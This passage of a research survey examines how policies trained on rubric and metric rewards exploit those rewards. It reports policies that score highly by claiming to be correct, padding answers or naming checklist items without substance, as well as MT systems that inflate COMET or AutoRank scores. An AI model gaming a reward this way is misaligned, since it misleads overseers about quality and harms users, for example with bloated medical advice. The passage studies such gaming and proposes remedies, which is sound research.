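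Other researchers have seen judges reward statements that lack substance. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges giving high scores to empty assurances and generic safety advice when the required content is missing altogether. In *OPD Before RL*, responses could score highly by claiming to be correct. The researchers regraded such responses with a judge that had to quote the supporting text for each content criterion.

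Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell, without a panel, when to stop training. They sampled answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the average log-probability per token of those answers with and without the rubric there. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. Within each run, changes in the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the best stopping points by the two measures were at most 100 steps apart. The same test showed that the training had achieved little. The panel gave the untrained medical model 0.75 when the rubric was in its prompt, about twice the best score the model reached without the rubric when trained with the weak judge.

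### Answers that meet more criteria but are worse

A more accurate judge did not solve the whole problem. For the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three panel models compared answers from before and after training. They favoured the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but favoured the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they did not.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
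|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the criteria rewarded. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9 per cent to the absence of errors or other faults. A writer can list the facts an answer should contain far more easily than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. The researchers call this evidence correlational because they did not train on a rebalanced rubric.

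The reversal also depends on how the comparison defined quality. The judges, none of them human, had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a short accurate answer. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they emphasize what the rubrics had neglected.

The stronger judge reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

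### Small criteria that outweigh a large one

In the beach rubric, story B beats story A even though nothing in story B is resolved. The criteria for a feeling and a smell, worth 3 points each, together outweigh the criterion for the ending, worth 5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the harm to the way a weighted sum lets smaller criteria outweigh a larger one, more than to gaps in the criteria.

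The researchers trained a separate policy for each of four domains (medicine, science, dialogue and writing), using models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In medicine they tracked two scores. Coverage is the share of credit earned on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, the kind of score that training raises. Appropriateness is based on criteria that physicians agreed on and training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged both. Its verdicts matched physicians' labels almost as well as the average physician's did (balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65).

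Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. A text gets a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group, so each group's score is its weight times the product of its yes/no scores, and the reward adds up the group scores. The beach rubric could have three groups: plot (connected events and a resolved ending, worth 8), content (things in the photos and no stock phrases, worth 6) and liveliness (a feeling and a sound or smell, worth 6). Story A then gets 14/20 = 0.70 and story B only 12/20 = 0.60, because its connected events earn nothing without a resolved ending.

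ProRubric also rewrites each group as a paragraph with a failure clause, which describes a flaw that would lose a response the group's credit. For the plot group, the flaw could be an ending that only makes a general remark about the day. The table gives the medical results for the smaller model.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
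| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by more than half. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the policy trained this way replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. ProRubric's policy met both in 5,277 characters. In a repeat of the weighted-sum training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

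The researchers detected the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points.

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so how the criteria are combined matters. A single overall score from a judge that had read the whole checklist did as well as ProRubric, as did a version with partial credit for each group, so these results don't show that an all-or-nothing rule is best. ProRubric also remained 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. It still adds up the group scores, so extra material raises the reward, and its answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

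A simpler method did better in medicine. Supervised training on example answers, each the highest-scoring of six under a rubric, reached 66.3 on appropriateness with about the same coverage as ProRubric. But its score fell 5.1 points on a set of hard science questions, where the policies trained with rubric rewards improved.

ProRubric's grouping requires one language model pass per prompt before training and no extra compute when the finished policy is used. The researchers did not measure how it affects the compute needed for judging during training. The method scored slightly lower than the weighted sum on research questions, where a good answer covers as much as possible.

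### Creative writing was the exception

Training on the weighted sum improved writing on every measure in the study. These included two benchmarks, Creative Writing v3 and WritingBench, which covers many kinds of writing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the responses on both.

| Training | WritingBench, 4 billion parameters | Creative Writing, 4 billion | WritingBench, 8 billion | Creative Writing, 8 billion |
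|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 27.9 | 53.9 | 36.0 |
| Example answers | 63.9 | 35.5 | 68.2 | 43.8 |
| Weighted sum | 64.6 | 35.0 | 68.1 | 38.9 |
| ProRubric | 67.1 | 37.7 | 69.1 | 43.1 |

Two model judges from different companies also compared texts without seeing a rubric. Leaving out ties and inconsistent verdicts, one judge preferred the untrained model's writing to the weighted-sum policy's in 0 per cent of pairs and the other in 1.4 per cent. In medicine, the same judges had preferred the untrained model in 65.7 and 93.6 per cent of pairs.

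One likely reason is that the writing criteria were harder to satisfy with superficial changes. Naming an item from the checklist raised the writing reward by 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. But adding unrequested material raised it by 18.9 points, almost as much as in medicine, and the researchers say they can't explain why writing improved anyway. The untrained models also scored low on both benchmarks, so they had more room to improve.

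No people read these texts. The judges' instructions mentioned unnecessary length, so the judges did not simply prefer longer writing, but model judges can all give high scores to a polished style that readers find overdone. The purple prose in the POLARIS experiments also came from a rubric, and the researchers noticed it by looking at the stories.

### Scoring on a random subset of criteria

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the criteria and the weighted sum unchanged, but at each training step it randomly removes some of the criteria and computes the reward from the rest, always keeping at least three. All texts sampled for the same prompt are scored on the same subset, so their rewards stay comparable. The judge already marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

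They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the models' answers to separate test questions. The table shows Sonnet's scores for the largest model, both the best and the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
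|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline without preventing it. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the run without dropout near its peak, around step 200, would have given a score of 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when no better judge is available to find the peak. Dropping 60 per cent of the medical criteria gave a late score of 27.7, lower than without dropout, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what matters.

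The smaller gains could be chance, since nearly every result comes from a single training run. Two runs of the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria dropped ended at 26.2 and 23.1, against 23.2 without dropout. The 8-billion-parameter model's 7-point gain in science is more convincing.

The idea behind the method is that a trick which satisfies one criterion no longer pays at every step. Suppose two answers each lead their group's average by 4 points of weight. The first owes its lead to one criterion with a weight of 4, the second to four criteria with a weight of 1. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both leads average 2. But the first is always either 4 or 0, while the second is usually 1, 2 or 3. In general, dropping a share f of the criteria at random adds a variance of

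f(1 − f) · Σ (weight · lead on that criterion)²

to an answer's total lead. For these two answers that is 4 and 1. Noise slows learning, so training should reinforce the one-criterion trick less steadily than broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and not as an established mechanism.

By the same reasoning, dropout should do little against a trick that satisfies many criteria at once, such as writing a longer answer, which has more chances to match each item. Dropout also cannot add a missing criterion or correct a judge that accepts empty claims under every criterion. If the designer does not exempt penalties and critical requirements, dropout hides them as often as trivial criteria.

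Near-duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same requirement and each has an even chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole, so the requirement disappears half the time. In reported comparisons, it raised the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain came from one pair of runs on the medical model that had two runs of each kind. In the other pair, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

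### Repairing a rubric before training

RubricArmor finds criteria that a rubric may be missing by attacking the rubric before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric for a question about the capital of France. The rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. RubricArmor searches for such answers in a loop.

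1. **Attack.** One model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes the defect.
2. **Check.** The judge confirms that the answer gets full marks. A separate quality judge, which does not see the rubric, confirms that the defect is real and serious.
3. **Repair.** Another model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact.

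The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. Rubrics barely grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on average in one test, so most repairs sharpened existing criteria.

The researchers first tested whether the rubrics could pick the better of two answers. Averaged over nine test sets, RubricArmor's rubrics were right 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 for the best earlier method and 70.1 for rubrics written in one go. Accuracy fell to 71.7 per cent when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the flawed answers.

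They then trained three small models with rubrics for 2,000 real user requests. RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. GPT-4.1 judged the final texts, with no human readers. For the smallest model, the length-adjusted win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 15.6 to 24.3 per cent, compared with 22.8 for the best rival rubrics. For the strongest model, it rose from 40.0 to 42.4, compared with 42.2 for the best rival. RubricArmor led on all the measures that adjust for length or style, which suggests that the models trained with it gained less from padding. They did not track a stronger judge's scores during training, so the results don't show whether exploitation fell.

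Building each rubric takes several rounds of language model calls, but this happens only once, before training. In the main tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite filled every role except the judge that marks answers against the rubric, so a defect that it cannot recognise will stay in the rubric. The nine test sets covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, chat and safety. A story rubric would be harder to repair this way, because the quality judge would have to decide whether a flat ending is a serious defect, with no correct answer to check against.

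## Evaluating a system that was trained on metrics

A system built using a metric tends to score higher on that metric, and often on related ones, than its text deserves. This distortion, called metric interference, makes it hard to tell from automatic scores whether a composite reward has improved the text. The best evidence comes from machine translation, where professional translators and other bilingual annotators judge many systems every year. In 2025 one system had the best automatic score in nearly every language pair, but the annotators ranked it anywhere from joint first to below tenth.

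### Choosing the best of twenty translations

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, examined two common ways that a metric influences a translation system. The first is through the choice of training data. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 80,000 example translations from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or with one of three metrics. On each metric, the model trained on data selected with that same metric scored best. Most scores were better than with random selection, so filtering probably helped, but the metrics couldn't show which filter was best.

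Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric to choose the output. The system samples several candidate translations, scores each one with the metric against every other candidate as a reference, and outputs the one with the highest average score. Suppose the metric gives candidates A and B a similarity of 0.8, A and C 0.6, and B and C 0.5. The averages are 0.70 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.55 for C, so the system outputs A. MBR decoding doesn't change the model, but it selects for texts that score well on the metric, as training with the metric as a reward does.

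Pombal and colleagues sampled 20 candidates per text from Tower-v2, a translation model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the results for English to Chinese. chrF measures the overlap in short runs of characters between a translation and a reference. COMET, BLEURT and CometKiwi are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. CometKiwi needs no reference.

| Candidate chosen by | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi |
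|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (most probable word each time) | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 |
| BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 |

Selecting by COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points but lowered chrF by 3.48 and BLEU by 4.25. According to earlier research that Pombal and colleagues cite, people prefer the higher-scoring of two ordinary systems over 90 per cent of the time when their COMET scores differ by more than one point. Pombal and colleagues think that figure is too high for a gain that comes from selecting by COMET.

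The translations most likely improved, but by less than the COMET scores suggest. Earlier human evaluations found that choosing outputs with quality metrics improves translations. The lower chrF and BLEU overlap scores don't prove that the translations got worse, since a good paraphrase also lowers both.

The same thing happened with language-model judges. In Chinese–English translation, selecting with the judge Prometheus 2 raised its average rating from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Selecting with a second judge, InstructScore, had similar effects. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) reports the same problem in summarisation and finds that larger pools of candidates make it worse.

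### Which translations cause the disagreement

Average scores can't show whether COMET and chrF disagree a little on every translation or a lot on some, so Pombal and colleagues compared the score changes for individual translations. As a control, they used the change from the 7-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter version, without using a metric to choose the output. COMET and chrF scores moved in the same direction for more than 70 per cent of those translations.

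When COMET was used to choose the output, it and chrF still agreed for about 63 per cent of translations. The averages disagreed because COMET rose and chrF fell for roughly a third of them. Translations whose chrF did not change still gained almost 2 COMET points on average.

The same distortion appeared when the researchers compared COMET with human scores. They used English–Chinese translations from a 2024 competition, produced by GPT-4 and by a version of Tower-v2 that used COMET for MBR. For a given difference in human scores, COMET was more favourable to the Tower-v2 system. Some of the gap could come from differences in style between the two models, but the result matches what happened when only the selection method changed.

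### Why a related metric is not an independent test

A common precaution is to optimise one metric and evaluate with another. This works only if the two metrics make different mistakes. Suppose metrics A and B each equal true quality plus an error, where true quality and both errors have a variance of 1 and the two errors correlate at 0.5. Among texts that score 2 points above average on A, true quality is on average 1 point higher than usual, and A's error accounts for the other point. B's error averages 0.5 points, so B shows a gain of 1.5 points. A metric with independent errors would show the true gain of 1 point.

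Pombal and colleagues found this kind of spillover between BLEURT and COMET, whose scores for individual translations correlate at 0.75. Selecting by BLEURT distorted the relation between COMET and chrF much as selecting by COMET did, though less strongly. This does not show in the table's averages, because COMET fell slightly when BLEURT was used to select the output. In the other three translation directions, the two metrics' averages moved together.

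### Correcting the scores with MintAdjust

Pombal and colleagues also proposed a correction, MintAdjust, which needs no human ratings.

1. Collect translations from a system that did not use the interfering metric, here COMET.
2. Score them with COMET and with several other metrics.
3. Train a regression model to predict each translation's COMET score from its other scores.
4. For the system under test, replace the COMET score with this prediction.

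If a translation scores 90 on COMET but its scores on other metrics are typical of translations that score 87 on COMET, its adjusted COMET score is 87. The other scores may be inflated too, but using several metrics is meant to dilute the bias.

The test of MintAdjust covered 11 language pairs from the 2024 competition, where Tower-v2 with COMET-based MBR had come first in every pair by automatic scores but not by human ones. The table reports soft pairwise accuracy, which compares the statistical confidence of human and metric rankings of two systems. If the p-value is 0.02 for the human scores and 0.30 for the metric, that pair of systems scores 1 − 0.28 = 0.72. The table averages these scores over system pairs that include the Tower-v2 system, and the last column keeps only comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

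| Measure | All pairs | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The gain over uncorrected COMET is tiny. A better version, which used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems' translations, reached 0.866. But it was the best of 18 variants on the same test data, and averaging those metrics on a common scale reached 0.846.

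The other rows matter more for choosing a test. Switching from COMET to another neural metric did not help, even though the translations had been selected with COMET. chrF has the least in common with COMET but did worst, so a test needs to be accurate as well as unrelated to the reward.

### The 2025 translation competition

MBR only selects among a model's outputs, whereas training on a reward changes the model. The 2025 competition at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, provides an example of reward training. It had 60 systems, and the organisers published a preliminary automatic ranking before the final human ranking to help participants write their system papers.

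*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own outputs. The ranking score, AutoRank, is itself a composite. For most languages, it averages xCOMET, MetricX, CometKiwi and two language-model judges after putting them on a common scale. The best system gets 1, the worst gets a score equal to the number of systems, and the rest are spaced by score, so an AutoRank of 4.2 does not mean fourth place.

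The final ranking in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) is based on human annotators, who marked errors in translations for 16 language pairs and, for 14 of them, also scored each passage from 0 to 100. These are some of the larger changes in rank for translations from English. A range means that the ranking could not reliably separate the systems. The human translation counts as one of the entries.

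| Target language | System | AutoRank | Human rank | Reported use of metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 11–16 | Reward |
| Egyptian Arabic | Command A | 8.6 | 3 | None |
| Japanese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 8–12 | Reward |
| Japanese | In2x | 2.3 | 9–16 | MBR |
| Japanese | Mistral Medium | 5.5 | 2–5 | None |
| Russian | Claude 4 | 8.7 | 3–5 | None |
| Chinese | Algharb | 4.2 | 1 | MBR and quality estimation |

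Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, had the best AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs. People ranked it joint first in two of those, Italian and Korean. Its training reward included a larger version of xCOMET and a language-model judge with the same style of prompt as AutoRank's judges. Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward that combines these two scores with a third for matching the reference's terminology.

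The English–Czech scores fit the interference explanation. Shy-hunyuan-MT led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.639 to 0.574 on xCOMET, but AutoRank's two judges rated Gemini equal or slightly higher. Averaging the five metrics hid this disagreement. People preferred Gemini, scoring it 88.7 to Shy-hunyuan-MT's 87.1.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, which was trained on metrics, was still the best open system under 20 billion parameters in 10 language pairs. Algharb used metrics to choose its outputs and came first in Chinese.

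### Other explanations for the moves

Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic when the target was Egyptian Arabic. Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 3.2 out of 100 on Egyptian Arabic, while GPT-4.1 scored 77.0. Metrics that aren't given the target dialect are likely to miss this error, whether or not a system was trained on them.

Human scores are also noisy, and annotators' scores correlated at only 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese. The annotators judged only the half or so of the test material on which the systems' translations differed most, so the human and metric rankings did not cover the same texts. The metrics scored whole paragraphs, although researchers have mostly tested them on sentences. Gemini also had its reasoning mode on, which may have improved its translations in ways the metrics did not measure.

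Comparing two systems built on Command A removes some of these differences. CommandA-WMT added preference tuning and MBR, among other changes. It had the better automatic ranking (AutoRank) in all eight language pairs where people judged both versions, but the better human score in only six. The exceptions were Egyptian Arabic, where it scored 34.6 against the original's 74.0, and Czech–German, where it scored 85.6 against 86.8.

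The Decoder's *Tencent open sources two high-performing translation models* reported that Tencent placed first in 30 of 31 language pairs, which matches the automatic ranking but not the human one. For the next competition, WMT (2026) announced that it would not release preliminary automatic results and planned to have people judge every system except obvious outliers.

### How well metrics and reward models match people

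Evaluation metrics and reward models both turn a text into a score. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that researchers in the two fields overlook each other's work, and tests whether specialised metrics can beat general models. The first test was to pick the better of two translations that people had rated similarly, which makes the choice hard. The table gives the percentage of correct choices; guessing would get 50.

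| Direction | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse, 32 billion parameters | CometKiwi, 0.55 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 71 | 62 | 59 |
| English–German | 61 | 69 | 68 |
| Chinese–English | 77 | 76 | 59 |
| English–Chinese | 80 | 79 | 86 |

The small metric did best on translations into Chinese and clearly worse on translations into English. Neither kind of evaluator is better for every task.

Gehrmann's second test checked whether a summary's claims came from the source article. A model trained on human judgements from the same dataset had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, compared with 0.42 to 0.50 for six language-model judges. The trained model had an advantage because it could learn the habits of the dataset's annotators. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89 per cent of summaries, compared with 73 per cent agreement among human raters. However, they were right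 only 70 and 74 per cent of the time, respectively.

A metric's accuracy can also change with the texts it scores. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) tested evaluators on translations from the 2025 competition. On English–Chinese, the rank correlation between the same version of CometKiwi and human scores was only 1.6 per cent, where 0 is chance. The best metric reached 5.2 per cent and the best language-model judge 23.1. For Russian, the best metric reached 8.6 per cent and the best judge 30.8. Noisy human scores lower all of these numbers, but they don't explain why the judges did so much better than the metrics.

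*Hy-MT3* (2026) also reports that language-model evaluators clearly outperformed chrF, COMET and xCOMET on the 2026 competition's data. Wu and colleagues then used one of these evaluators, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to select their 2026 entry, so Gemini's scores are no longer an independent assessment of that entry.

### Designing a sound test

A test of a composite reward should compare the model trained on it with at least the model before reward training, a version trained on the best single component, and versions that each leave out one component. All the trained versions should use the same data and number of training steps. Shy-hunyuan-MT's human rankings can't show what its reward contributed, because people didn't judge a version without it.

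The automatic measures used for testing should not be used for training, choosing weights or deciding when to stop. They should also differ from the reward in their references, training data and underlying models. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) follows part of this advice. It uses one metric only to select translations, evaluates them with five others, and adds a human evaluation for English–Japanese. One of the five, xCOMET, is closely related to the selection metric, so agreement between those two is weaker evidence of translation quality.

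If a model was trained to write stories that overlap with reference stories, GROOViST would be a more independent test than METEOR because it compares each story with the photos and doesn't use references. Its scores would still need to be checked against readers' ratings of the trained model's stories.

Human readers should compare pairs of texts without knowing which system wrote them, and say which text they prefer overall. The human study of ReCo-RL's three-part reward did not include this question. Separate groups of readers can then judge the qualities that the reward includes.

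A test needs more comparisons to detect a smaller preference. It needs about 195 independent pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 60-to-40 preference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and about 780 for a 55-to-45 preference.

These comparisons should cover several stages of training, because quality can peak while the reward is still rising, as the panel of judges found in the rubric experiments. Readers could judge the starting model and three or four later stages, and automatic measures could cover the stages in between. If the readers' votes decide which stage to keep, the final test should use new prompts, because the chosen stage may have won partly by luck on the original prompts.

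Asking about both overall preference and individual qualities helps to locate a fault.

| Component score | Readers' rating of that quality | Overall preference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The component may be helping |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | The reward neglects another quality |
| Rises | Flat or falls | Flat or falls | The component no longer measures that quality |
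| Rises | Flat | Rises | Something else improved the text |

The designer can then test the explanation using the versions with one component removed. If removing the coherence score changes neither readers' coherence ratings nor their overall preference, the designer has little reason to keep it.
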